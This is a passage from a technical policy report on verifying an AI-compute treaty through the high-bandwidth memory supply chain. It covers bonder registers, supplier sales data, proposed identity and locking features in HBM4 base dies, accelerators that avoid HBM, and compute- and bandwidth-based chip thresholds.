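An HBM bonder probably places far fewer dies than the formula predicts. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators of 2026 use 52% of the world's HBM. At eight stacks per accelerator, world output would be about 91 million stacks a year. If every stack has twelve dies, bonders have to place about 91 million dies a month. At SemiAnalysis's speeds, between 126 and 252 bonders could do all of that work, not counting failed stacks. Yet Hanmi alone planned to be able to build 420 in a year, and Micron ordered about 50 from it in early 2025. Either bonders place HBM dies far more slowly than SemiAnalysis's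 speeds, or memory makers own many more bonders than they need.

Both may be true, and either makes a bonder count a poor measure of output. At the quoted speeds, CXMT would need only 8 to 16 bonders for its 505,000 stacks a month. If inspectors found 50, they couldn't tell from the count whether the machines were slow, idle or making undeclared stacks, so they would have to time the machines at work and read the placement logs. A count is more useful at a site that has declared no HBM, where even one suitable bonder needs an explanation.

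### What suppliers' sales figures show

Without a register, outsiders can look for clues in the accounts of listed suppliers. Besi, the leading maker of die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, reports its revenue from China every quarter. According to Epoch AI, Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first six months of the year, after Besi had repeatedly reported weak Chinese demand. Its total orders reached a record €250 million in the fourth quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. The number of hybrid bonders ordered more than doubled again in the first quarter of 2026.

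Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. China's share of Besi's sales can rise because sales elsewhere fall. If Besi's Chinese sales had not changed, a 55% drop in its other sales would have produced the same increase from 27% to 45%. The record orders make that explanation unlikely, but they cover all countries and all of Besi's products, so they don't show how many hybrid bonders went to China.

The figures also do not show what Chinese buyers are making. YMTC uses hybrid bonding for storage memory, and Huawei plans to use it to stack logic dies, so a monitor who treated the whole increase as preparation for HBM could be badly wrong. The accounts leave out a large part of the market because EV Group, the only key supplier of wafer-to-wafer bonders on Epoch AI's list, is private and publishes no financial results.

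Besi's figures still give a treaty body reason to ask questions. With access to the company's order book, it could find out which factories received the machines and then visit them.

### Machines with other uses, old stock and Chinese substitutes

Many of these machines do ordinary packaging work. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel used many of its nearly 300 thermocompression bonders for packages that cheaper equipment could have handled, and that a plant in Malaysia was due to double the number. At the quoted speeds, 300 bonders could place more dies than the HBM industry needs, but Intel makes no HBM and its machines may not suit stacks of very thin dies. A register that treated every thermocompression bonder as a sign of HBM production would produce hundreds of false alarms at Intel alone. Inspectors would do better to look for a combination of machines, such as bonders, wafer grinders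 and testers for stacked memory, at one site or neighbouring sites.

Leaving out general-purpose machines would create the opposite problem, because a state that could accept very low yields might still get some HBM stacks from them. Ordinary machines for placing chips handle 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and cost about $450,000, and the ovens that melt the solder afterwards are cheap. SemiAnalysis says memory makers chose thermocompression for HBM because it can handle thinner dies, so the ordinary machines are a poor substitute.

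Equipment that China bought before a treaty would be harder to track. AI Frontiers cites an analysis which found that CXMT had probably stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Some of it may have spent months in storage, since CXMT's conversion equipment was not yet in place in September 2025. Inspectors could check suppliers' lists of what they shipped, but suppliers may not know which machines the first buyer resold. China would have to declare all its existing machines when it joined the treaty, including any still in storage, and inspectors would have to ask about each serial number on the suppliers' lists that was missing from the declaration.

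Those lists would not include Chinese machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Naura, which has 30% of China's market for etching tools, now offers machines for etching TSVs, depositing the films inside them and cleaning wafers before bonding. Maxwell has developed a hybrid bonder, and U-Precision offers unspecified HBM packaging equipment. According to the article, there was no indication of how ready any of these tools were for mass production. Epoch AI adds that Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and that Hwatsing has become China's leading maker of the polishing machines that prepare surfaces for bonding.

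China may be weakest in thermocompression bonders. In May 2025 TrendForce cited EE Times China's view that PrecisioNext was the only Chinese contender and had not proved its machines in mass production, though that assessment is now more than a year old. Tom's Hardware argues that new tools would also slow CXMT's progress on yield, particularly if it lacked good inspection equipment. Slow progress on yield is a serious obstacle for a company that needs to make a profit, but a state that wanted 1,500 undeclared stacks could throw away most of what it made.

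A register limited to foreign suppliers would therefore cover less of China's equipment each year. To keep it complete, Naura, Maxwell and the other Chinese toolmakers would have to enter every machine they built. Inspectors would have to check those entries at the toolmakers' factories by comparing the machines that leave with purchases of parts such as motors, heaters and cameras. US officials have no comparable access today. The December 2024 rule covers even Chinese machines containing Chinese chips made with US equipment, but CSIS reports that Washington doesn't expect Chinese firms to obey it inside China.

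## Identity features in the logic die beneath an HBM4 stack

Shipment ledgers and machine registers work only if people record serial numbers honestly. Inspectors could check those records more easily if each stack had an electronic identity that was hard to copy. The obvious place for it is the base die, which can hold much more circuitry in HBM4 than in earlier generations.

### Who makes the base dies

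HBM4's base die moved from a DRAM process to a logic process because it needs twice as many data connections as before. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* reports that routing them all on a DRAM process was close to impossible. Logic processes, which chipmakers developed for processors, fit more transistors and finer wiring into the same area.

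The three big HBM makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, have taken different approaches to the logic die, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026), TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Moves Custom HBM Logic Die to 2nm Foundry Process* (2026) and Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

| Memory maker | HBM4 base die | Plans for later base dies |
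|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12-nanometre class | Reportedly considering Intel for some HBM4E |
| Samsung | Its own foundry, 4 nanometres | Custom dies on processes down to 2 nanometres |
| Micron | In-house | TSMC, for standard and custom HBM4E |

SK hynix said that some of the reports about its plans were untrue.

SK hynix's use of TSMC for base dies already gives inspectors a new check. Each stack has one base die, so TSMC's shipments set an upper limit on the number of HBM4 stacks that SK hynix can build. About 450 base dies fit on a wafer, so the world's annual output of roughly 91 million stacks would need only about 200,000 wafers, before yield losses. The check is weaker for Samsung because it makes both the base dies and the memory.

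Custom base dies will do more than standard ones. The memory controller, which turns a processor's requests into DRAM commands, is normally on the processor die. In August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, which moves the controller into the base die. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs this base die, memory makers build it, and a private link to the processor replaces the standard connection. Amazon will be the first partner, starting with its Trainium4 accelerator. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth* reports that volume shipments should begin in 2027. Samsung (2026) plans to send customers its first samples of custom HBM the same year. Nvidia promises more bandwidth, lower power use and more room on the processor, but its announcement doesn't mention any identity feature.

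### The serial numbers stacks already have

An early version of the HBM standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, requires every stack to have a readable register containing a unique 34-bit serial number, a manufacturer code, and the year and week of manufacture. A tester can read it through a slow test port separate from the main data connections. Vatsal Patel of Cadence writes in *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (2024) that every generation up to HBM3 has this port and that it can return a unique device identity. HBM4 probably keeps both the port and the identity.

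Even the manufacturing date could be useful. If a Samsung stack in a Huawei accelerator was made in 2025, it must have reached Huawei after the US controls took effect. An earlier date would not show whether the stack arrived before or after the controls, because a distributor can sell old stock.

A plain serial number is easy to imitate. The register returns the same value every time, so a counterfeit could return a number copied from a declared stack. If inspectors read the number through the accelerator's software, the owner could also alter that software. JEDEC's standard provides test pins that must connect straight to the outside of the package, which might let inspectors bypass the software. However, each memory maker decides what those pins do.

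### What researchers have proposed

No published proposal appears to explain how a base die could verify a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI computing, none of them in the memory. Petrie and Aarne come closest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposing a "guarantee processor", housed in an enclosure that reveals tampering, that checks how an accelerator is used. They mention that new firmware might let an accelerator's existing memory components run such checks, but the option they call promising is to modify the accelerator's network controller. Some security research on HBM addresses other threats, such as the heat attacks in *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (2025).

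The features described below are therefore inferences from work on secure accelerators and other chips. No memory maker is known to offer them.

### A secret key in each base die

The simplest feature would be a secret key and a circuit that signs messages with it. An inspector would send a random number, receive a signature and check it with the matching public key. The public key doesn't reveal the secret one, and because each check uses a new number, replaying an old signature wouldn't work.

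The manufacturer could write the key into fuses, tiny links that an electric current changes permanently. HBM makers already have the technology, because JEDEC's standard requires fuses for permanent repairs. Alternatively, the die could use a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing differences between chips. The die would recompute its key from that output at each start-up, so a thief could not read the key from fuses while the power was off. The die would need error correction to produce the same key in a cool laboratory and in a stack running at 85°C.

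Researchers have also built PUFs from DRAM. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2026) explains that many early designs don't suit a working machine because they either need the memory to be switched off and on for every check or take minutes. Newer designs are faster. *In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (2026) obtained reliable signatures from 112 ordinary DDR4 chips by activating several rows of memory cells at once. If the method also worked in HBM, inspectors could identify the DRAM dies in a stack as well as its base die.

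*Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) describes two stages in using a PUF, enrolment and authentication. For a treaty, the best time for enrolment would be when the foundry tests its base-die wafers. Inspectors would record each die's public key before the die went to the memory maker, and every registered die would later have to be accounted for in a stack, in stock or in scrap. If the memory maker enrolled finished stacks itself, it could leave some out.

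Inspectors would choose accelerators at random and query every stack in them, without taking the packages apart. As with X-rayed packages, a sample of about 300 would probably find unregistered memory if 1% of a site's accelerators contained it. When a stack was scrapped or stolen, the treaty body would revoke its key. The stack would still work, but any later answer that used the key would show that someone had filed a false report or copied the key.

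### Memory that works only with an approved processor

The base die and the processor beside it could also authenticate each other, with the base die keeping its DRAM locked until the processor passed. Memory removed from a package would then be worthless, which would have blocked the alleged trade through Taiwan.

The memory maker would build the treaty body's public key into the base die and ship the stack locked for everything except testing. After the packaging plant joined the stack to a processor, the treaty body would sign a certificate identifying both, and the base die would record the pairing in its fuses. A permanent pairing would place little burden on honest owners because, as Vatsal Patel notes, nobody can replace the HBM in a finished package.

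Research on packages with chips from several suppliers offers ways to authenticate the chips when inspectors don't trust the packaging plant. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) proposes that several chips in a package jointly check the others without revealing their raw signatures. *InterPUF* (2026) puts a PUF in the interposer. Both are designed to catch counterfeit or substituted chips, which is close to what a treaty would need.

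The check would run at every start-up, but it wouldn't protect data sent afterwards. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's current security features control access to HBM but leave its contents unencrypted, because encryption would slow every memory access. An unapproved processor might therefore use the memory after an approved one had unlocked it. Inspectors could use X-rays to look for the extra die.

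Revocation would have a much greater effect than it would for a simple identity, because an accelerator would lose access to its memory if the treaty body stopped renewing its processor's certificate. States may refuse to depend on hardware that a foreign body can disable, and Ansari considers this kind of political objection the main obstacle to remote shutdown. Mistakes would also disable working accelerators. If one stack in 10,000 wrongly rejected its processor, about one in 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each would fail, or roughly 4,700 of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

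NVHBM may provide some of this protection by accident. A processor without Nvidia's private link couldn't use the memory directly, even though nothing checks its identity. But Nvidia plans to offer the same design to many customers, so a stolen stack could still fit another customer's processor.

### Signed records of use and location

All data entering or leaving a stack passes through its base die, which could count the bytes and sign the total. That total would be a poor measure of how much computing the accelerator had done. An H100 running at full speed performs roughly 300 operations for each byte it could read from memory in the same time, but generating text for a single user takes only about one operation per byte. The same memory traffic could therefore accompany amounts of computing that differ roughly 300-fold.

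Running time would be better to record. DRAM loses its data unless the memory controller refreshes it regularly. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) uses an HBM4 model with a refresh every 3.9 microseconds. The base die could roughly measure running time by counting refreshes, since a processor that skipped too many would corrupt its own data. To preserve the record when power is lost, the die could blow one fuse for each day of use, or about 1,800 over five years.

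The manufacturer would add the counter to the base die, and inspectors would record its starting value when the accelerator was installed. At later visits they would ask for a signed reading and compare it with the owner's declaration. If the counter had advanced in an accelerator declared idle, that would be strong evidence of cheating. If a counter failed, the treaty body would revoke its key and count the accelerator as unmonitored until inspectors examined it.

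A stack's location is harder to verify. Ansari describes a method in which trusted servers send a chip a challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A memory stack has no network connection and would have to reply through the processor, which would add a delay. The delay could make the stack seem farther away than it was, but not nearer. If signing took ten milliseconds and inspectors couldn't reliably subtract that time, they could establish only that the stack was within about 1,500 kilometres of the server.

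### Objections to using the base die

Area and heat are minor problems. Ansari cites a signature-checking circuit that needs about 40,000 transistors. Even at a tenth of the H100's transistor density, the circuit would occupy 0.004 square millimetres. A block 100 times as large, with room for signing, key storage and counters, would fill about 0.3% of an HBM4 base die. At the power density that Yogananda and Li assume for logic, this larger block would use 0.06 watts and warm the hottest DRAM die in a sixteen-die stack by 0.13°C.

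Much larger additions also seem possible. In the same study's simulations, moving the whole memory controller into the base die and replacing the standard connection added 7 square millimetres and 1.9 watts. This raised the peak temperature from 85.0°C to 89.5°C, still below the 95°C limit. Most of the extra heat came from the link to the processor, and with a more efficient link the stack ran cooler than before.

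Keys are a bigger worry, because a state with a good laboratory can probably extract the key from a chip it owns. Each die should therefore have a different key, so that one extraction gives the cheat only one false identity. If the cheat used that identity in many stacks, inspectors would notice as soon as two gave the same answer. Petrie and Aarne argue that verification needs only hardware that shows signs of tampering, whereas controlling future use requires hardware that disables itself before an attacker succeeds. By that standard, a lock on the memory would be much harder to secure than an identity.

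The parties would also have to trust whoever makes the die. China might suspect that a base die from TSMC contains a hidden off switch, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese foundry kept copies of the keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features inside chips. Inspectors could scan sample dies, but Baker and colleagues treat checking a scanned layout against the published design as an unsolved research problem. Scanning will get harder as base dies move from 12-nanometre processes to 3 or 2. A small, separate block with an open design would be easier to examine than a feature spread across the die.

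Older stacks would lack these features but remain usable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with new built-in hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. If new base dies took as long and work began in January 2027, they would finish displacing older ones sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

Makers outside the agreement would leave the identity feature out. A hidden stacking line in a member state could also avoid it by putting diverted DRAM on base dies that lack the feature. A treaty could require all new stacks to have a registered key, which would make any new stack without one a violation. But inspectors would still have to find the accelerator that contained the stack.

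### Base die or accelerator

Most of these functions would work better in the accelerator.

| Task | Base die | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Build on existing security hardware | Only a serial number, a test port and fuses | The H100 has built-in keys, checks its firmware and can sign reports about its state |
| Measure computing | Sees only memory traffic | Can count operations, though current counters are not secure |
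| Report location | Must reply through the processor | Can reply through the server's network connection |
| Detect reused memory | Yes | Only if the stacks have secure identities |
| Cover many chip designers | One standard die can serve several | Each designer has to add the feature |

The last advantage may shrink as customers order their own base dies. Even so, memory and processors often come from different companies, so a cheat would have to defeat both companies' security features.

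If a treaty relied on accelerators for records of use and location, the base die would need to provide only a signed identity. A signed identity is the least intrusive of the features. It adds almost nothing to the die's area or heat, and a stack that failed the identity check would keep working. Makers could try it in custom base dies, which they are still designing, before asking JEDEC to add it to the standard.

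## AI accelerators that do not use HBM

Most of the checks described so far do not work on an accelerator without HBM, because it has no HBM stacks to count and no base dies to query. Some designs have no interposer either. To get bandwidth, some designers surround the logic die with memory made for phones or graphics cards, some put the memory on the logic die itself, and others bond DRAM directly onto the logic die.

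| Accelerator | Source of bandwidth | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Probably phone-type memory | 919 | 128 | 1.6 | In commercial use |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | Graphics memory | About 1,000 | 96 | 1.6 | On sale |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Phone memory | – | 768 | 7.4 | Listed as an active product |
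| Cerebras WSE-3 | Memory on the logic die | 125,000 (16-bit, advertised peak) | 44 | 21,000 | On sale |
| Groq, first generation | Memory on the logic die | 750 | 0.23 | 80 | Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 |
| Qualcomm AI250 | DRAM stacked on logic | – | – | 133 ("effective") | Samples due in mid-2027 |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | HBM | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | On sale since 2022 |

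The 950PR figures come from Huawei's white paper on the chip, as quoted in *Ascend 910*, an online reference on Huawei's accelerators.

### Phone and graphics memory

Phones use a low-power type of DRAM called LPDDR, and graphics cards use a fast type called GDDR. Both can connect to a processor through ordinary wiring, so neither needs an interposer. Each LPDDR or GDDR chip has far fewer data connections than an HBM stack, so designers run the connections faster or add more chips to compensate.

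Huawei's 950PR matters most for a treaty, because its design is probably a response to China's shortage of HBM. It uses the same compute dies as the 950DT, which has faster memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) called the 950PR's memory a "low-cost HBM". Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR. A purported photograph of the package shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM, and CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM when mass production of the 950PR began. Epoch AI says the memory could also be a custom design between HBM and LPDDR. TrendForce reports that Huawei has not disclosed where or how its supplier makes the memory.

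An X-ray of the package would show an inspector whether the memory is stacked like HBM. But the US definition of controlled memory might not cover stacked memory if it were slow enough. The definition applies only above 2 GB a second per square millimetre, so memory with a total bandwidth of 1,600 GB a second and an area of at least 800 square millimetres falls outside it. Eight stacks with the footprint of HBM4 would cover about 1,130 square millimetres.

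Huawei began selling the 950PR in March 2026 on a card called the Atlas 350. The card has 112 GB of memory and costs about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. On 30 November Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers abroad, as TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports.

A successor, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter of 2027. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the chip's 4-bit speed will be double what Huawei's earlier plans implied. The 960PR may or may not use HBM. Epoch AI found no sign in Huawei's memory plans that the company intended to make more chips without HBM, but those plans are hard to interpret because Huawei applies the term "HBM" to the 950PR.

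Huawei has used phone memory before. Its *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide 12* lists a card with up to 96 GB of LPDDR4X and a bandwidth of only 408 GB a second. Qualcomm has reached much higher bandwidth with phone memory. Its *AI200* page describes a rack of 56 cards with a combined bandwidth of 414 TB a second and a power rating of 140 kilowatts (kW), or about 3 TB a second per kilowatt. By comparison, a Huawei server with eight 950DTs has 32 TB a second of HBM bandwidth and draws up to 14.5 kW, or 2.2 TB a second per kilowatt.

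The comparison is rough, because both power figures include processors and other equipment, and Huawei depends on an older manufacturing process. Still, it shows that phone memory need not be slow if a designer uses enough of it. Intel also chose phone memory for Crescent Island, an accelerator with 160 GB of LPDDR5X. Intel announced it in October 2025 and planned to send customers samples in the second half of 2026.

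### Memory on the logic die

Processors keep the data they need most often in SRAM, a type of memory built from the same kind of transistors as the logic. It is extremely fast but takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM, so most chips have only a little of it.

Cerebras, a US company, gets around this by leaving the wafer whole. Its WSE-3 is a single piece of silicon of about 46,000 square millimetres, about the area of 57 H100 dies, with 44 GB of SRAM spread across it. Groq, another US company, connected hundreds of ordinary-sized dies. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need the SRAM of about 300 first-generation Groq chips or two Cerebras wafers.

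Both designs replace HBM with logic silicon. A state that used them to avoid memory checks would need many more wafers from a logic fab.

### DRAM bonded onto logic

An HBM stack sends its data sideways to the processor, through the edge of the logic die. Doubling a die's width and length quadruples its area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of its edges. Epoch AI explains that bonding memory above or below the logic avoids the limit set by edge length, because the connections can cover the whole face of the die.

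Qualcomm announced a product of this kind in June 2026, in a press release on its data-centre plans (Qualcomm, 2026). In its method, which it calls high bandwidth compute, simple operations that need a lot of data run next to the memory, and the main processor does the rest. Qualcomm (2026) later said that this lets the arithmetic use the memory's internal bandwidth instead of waiting for data to pass through a narrow external interface.

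Qualcomm's *AI250* page lists an "effective" bandwidth of 133 TB a second per card. Its *AI accelerators* page puts the later AI300 at 54 times the AI200's bandwidth, or about 400 TB a second. These figures aren't directly comparable with the H100's 3.35 TB a second, because only operations next to the memory can use the full bandwidth.

Accounts of the package differ. In Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm reveals HBC near memory AI architecture*, a Qualcomm executive said that the logic sits directly beneath the DRAM stack, with no silicon interposer, and that standard packaging is enough. Peddie, in *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory*, also describes DRAM stacked on a logic die. But LaPedus, in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies*, concluded from a company video that the AI chip and the DRAM stack sit side by side, as they do with HBM. Both descriptions could be right if each stack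 has its own logic underneath and the main processor sits beside it.

If the executive's account is correct, counting interposers would miss these chips. A register of bonders might still reveal them, because making them requires stacking DRAM. Wafer sampling could also detect the DRAM dies, as long as inspectors look for any die designed for stacking and not just for HBM's data connections.

A treaty that named HBM specifically would soon be out of date. LaPedus reports that SK hynix and Sandisk are standardising a stacked form of flash memory, and that Intel and a SoftBank subsidiary plan to commercialise another type of high-bandwidth memory.

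### When bandwidth limits the work

Whether a chip without HBM is a serious substitute depends on how many operations the work requires for each byte read from memory. A chip can keep its arithmetic units busy only if that number is at least as high as its own ratio:

operations per byte = operations a second ÷ bytes read a second

By the white paper's more precise figure, the 950PR has slightly more bandwidth for its arithmetic speed than the H100, though less than half as much in total. That figure, 919 trillion 8-bit operations a second, gives a ratio of 574 operations per byte at 1.6 TB a second. Huawei's round figure of 1,000 trillion gives 625. The slower version on the Atlas 350 card, with 804 trillion operations and 1.4 TB a second, also comes to 574. The H100, with 1,979 trillion operations and 3.35 TB a second, comes to about 591. The fastest 950DT has a ratio of only 259.

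Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tokens by large square tables of weights. If a table has *n* rows and columns, and the chip processes *B* tokens at once, it performs 2*Bn*² operations. With 8-bit numbers it reads *n*² bytes of weights and moves another 2*Bn* bytes of inputs and results:

operations per byte = 2*B* ÷ (1 + 2*B*/*n*)

For a table with 8,192 rows, a 950PR must process about 310 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 320 for an H100 and about 130 for a 950DT. Training easily exceeds these numbers. A batch of 8,192 tokens gives about 5,500 operations per byte, nearly ten times what the 950PR needs.

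Many recent models send each token to only a few of their "experts", which are separate groups of weights, so the batch has to be larger. If each expert processes one token in 32, the 950PR needs a batch of about 9,900 tokens. Large training runs use batches of millions of tokens, though developers have to divide them among chips. Some training steps involve little arithmetic per byte at any batch size, but they should take up no larger a share of the 950PR's time than of the H100's.

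Reading a user's prompt, which engineers call prefill, also processes many tokens at once. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for prefill. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip can write the answer, which is called decoding, as in the H100 example near the start. When decoding for a single user, the chip performs about two operations per byte read from memory, so a 950PR would use about 0.35% of its arithmetic speed. Reading 80 GB of weights once takes 50 milliseconds on a 950PR and 20 milliseconds on a 950DT.

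Serving many users together doesn't help with the stored context of each conversation, which the chip has to read separately for each user.

### Training without HBM

By this arithmetic, a developer could do large-batch training about as efficiently on the 950PR as on the H100 if the software were equally good. Reinforcement learning is harder because it involves decoding, which the model does to generate many trial answers. A program or another model then scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones.

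Suppose decoding takes a share *g* of the time on 950DTs. Each 950PR has 2.5 times less bandwidth, so the same work on the same number of 950PRs would take:

relative time = (1 − *g*) + 2.5*g*

The work takes 1.75 times as long if decoding takes half the time, and about twice as long if it takes 70%. A developer could reduce this slowdown by using 950PRs for the training steps and reserving chips with HBM for decoding. Huawei's product line already divides prefill and decoding in this way, so a small supply of HBM can support more computing than one would estimate from the number of stacks.

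Patel and colleagues gave no figures for their harsher verdict that phone and graphics memory is unsuitable for training leading models or serving them on a large scale. The calculation above supports them on the 950PR's weakness at decoding, but a state with enough chips could still run a job that takes twice as long. It gives no support to their verdict on large-batch training without decoding. The AI200 has more than twice the H100's bandwidth per card, so their verdict on serving seems too broad to apply to all phone memory.

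Huawei's advice is closer to theirs. Xu recommended the 950DT for training and the 950PR only for prefill and for recommendation systems, such as those that choose products to show online shoppers. But a company selling two chips will recommend the one with more bandwidth for the more demanding work.

Evidence from actual training runs is thinner. In 2023 Cerebras trained a family of language models called Cerebras-GPT on 16 of its earlier wafer-scale systems. The largest had 13 billion weights and learned from about 257 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

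6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 257 × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

That is one-fiftieth of the strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP used earlier. Cerebras reported that training sped up almost in proportion to the number of systems, but this doesn't show what share of their peak speed the systems reached. The run shows that developers can train a language model without HBM. It is only weak evidence about training with phone memory, because the systems used SRAM, which has more bandwidth than the training needed.

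Software may be a bigger obstacle than memory for Huawei. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. Those chips predated the 950PR and had HBM.

### Which chips escape both checks

Avoiding HBM doesn't always mean avoiding advanced packaging.

| Accelerator | Would a count of HBM stacks find it? | Would a count of advanced packages find it? |
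|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not | Probably |
| RTX Pro 6000 | No | No |
| Qualcomm AI200 | No | Probably not |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | No | No, because it stays a whole wafer |
| Groq, first generation | No | No |
| Qualcomm AI250 | Only if the treaty covers all stacked DRAM | Not if standard packaging is enough |

The 950PR joins two compute dies and two input-output dies in one package, and Tom's Hardware assumes that this takes some form of advanced packaging from a company other than TSMC. If so, inspectors at Chinese packaging plants might be able to count it. However, Huawei could probably redesign it to need only an ordinary package, which would make it somewhat slower. AMD has sold server processors with several dies on an ordinary package base for years. It also plans an industrial chip with up to 32 GB of LPDDR5X on the same kind of base, though LaPedus gives its bandwidth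 as only 288 GB a second.

The RTX Pro 6000 is harder for inspectors to monitor. It has a single logic die, with memory chips around the die on the circuit board. Epoch AI notes that the card's 4-bit speed and bandwidth are similar to the 950PR's, and suspects that US laboratories may already use it for prefill. Workstations also use the card for graphics, so finding one is not evidence of a hidden training run.

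### The cost in chips, power and networking

A state that relied on the Atlas 350 would need more than twice as many accelerators as one that used H100s. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a 100-day run at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. It counts only the accelerators' power use, at 700 watts for an H100 and 600 for an Atlas 350.

| | H100 | Atlas 350 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 989 | 425 |
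| Accelerators for 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 680 |
| Power for 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2 MW | 0.4 MW |
| Accelerators for 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 680,000 |
| Power for 10²⁷ FLOP | 200 MW | 410 MW |

The penalty would hardly deter anyone from the smaller run, since the cards would cost about $11 million and draw as much power as three of Qualcomm's racks. The larger run would need nearly as many chips as the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly plans to ship in 2026, and its power supply would be hard to hide. If weaker software cut the Atlas 350 to 25% of its peak speed, the number of cards and the power needed would both rise by 60%.

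Very little of this penalty comes from the memory. The 950DTs in Huawei's eight-chip server have the same 8-bit speed as the Atlas 350, about 804 trillion operations a second each. Huawei needs more chips than Nvidia mainly because its logic is weaker, and it would need them even with HBM. Giving up HBM adds to the number of chips needed only when bandwidth limits the work, as in decoding, where it would take almost three Atlas 350s to match the bandwidth of one 950DT.

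The 680 cards have a total memory capacity of 76 TB, which would be more than enough for the smaller run. By a common rule of thumb, a developer would use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with about 90 billion weights. The model needs about 1.5 TB at 16 bytes per weight, which is enough to store the weights and the extra values kept during training.

Networking could be a bigger problem, depending on how Huawei sells the chip. Direct links connect at most four Atlas 350 cards, at 318 GB a second per card. An H100 can exchange 900 GB a second with the seven others in its server. Training across 170 separate groups of four would leave the cards waiting for one another more often. But the 950PR itself supports about 2 TB a second, and Huawei also planned to offer it in servers for its SuperPoDs, which link thousands of chips.

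Inspectors at a data centre should therefore check how the chips are cabled together as well as which chips are installed. A few hundred Atlas 350s in groups of four are more likely to be serving users than training a large model, while the same chips in a SuperPoD could be doing either. This distinction may not last, since Huawei is designing the 960PR to work in groups of up to 4,096.

### Defining covered chips by compute

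A treaty could avoid arguments about what counts as HBM by covering every chip above a certain computing speed. US export controls already do this with a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

The score is the highest result at any precision. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a designer from changing the score much by quoting a different precision. The H100 scores about 15,800, the RTX Pro 6000 about 8,000, the 950PR about 7,800 and a first-generation Groq chip 6,000. All four exceed 4,800, the main threshold the United States set in October 2023, regardless of the memory they use.

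A threshold for each chip encourages companies to design chips that score just below it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card scored above the US threshold of 4,800, so the company made a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090D, for China. A chip that scores 4,800 can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and about 960 of them could complete the smaller training run in 100 days. A threshold of 480 would raise that to 9,600 chips but would also cover many ordinary gaming cards. The US threshold would be much more useful for limiting the larger run, because a state would need 960,000 chips just below it.

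A limit on compute alone could also miss chips designed mainly for decoding. Qualcomm's specifications for the AI200 give no arithmetic speed, so outsiders can't work out its score. Its bandwidth of 7,400 GB a second is easier to judge. Like the US licensing rule of January 2026, a treaty could limit both compute and bandwidth, and cover any chip that exceeded either limit. A score limit of 4,800 would catch the 950PR, and the US rule's bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB a second would catch the AI200.

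The treaty would have to specify where to measure bandwidth. For DRAM bonded onto logic, a measurement at the edge of the stack could miss most of the bandwidth, because much of the data never leaves the stack. Inspectors would need to measure how quickly data reaches the arithmetic units.

Inspectors would have to test compute in a similar way. A maker could use software to slow a chip during an inspection and remove the limit later, so the score should reflect what the hardware can do. Inspectors could run test programs on sample chips and compare the results with the number of arithmetic units visible in the die's layout. For a design like the RTX Pro 6000, they could count the dies at the logic fab, because the chip would not appear in a memory maker's HBM records or an advanced packaging plant's accounts.

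## China's domestic memory and packaging capacity

Chinese companies can make every part of an accelerator that a treaty might count. SMIC makes logic dies, CXMT has begun making HBM, and several packaging contractors can join the two. Inspectors will have to count this output if China joins the treaty; otherwise, the members will have to estimate it.

### CXMT's move to HBM3E

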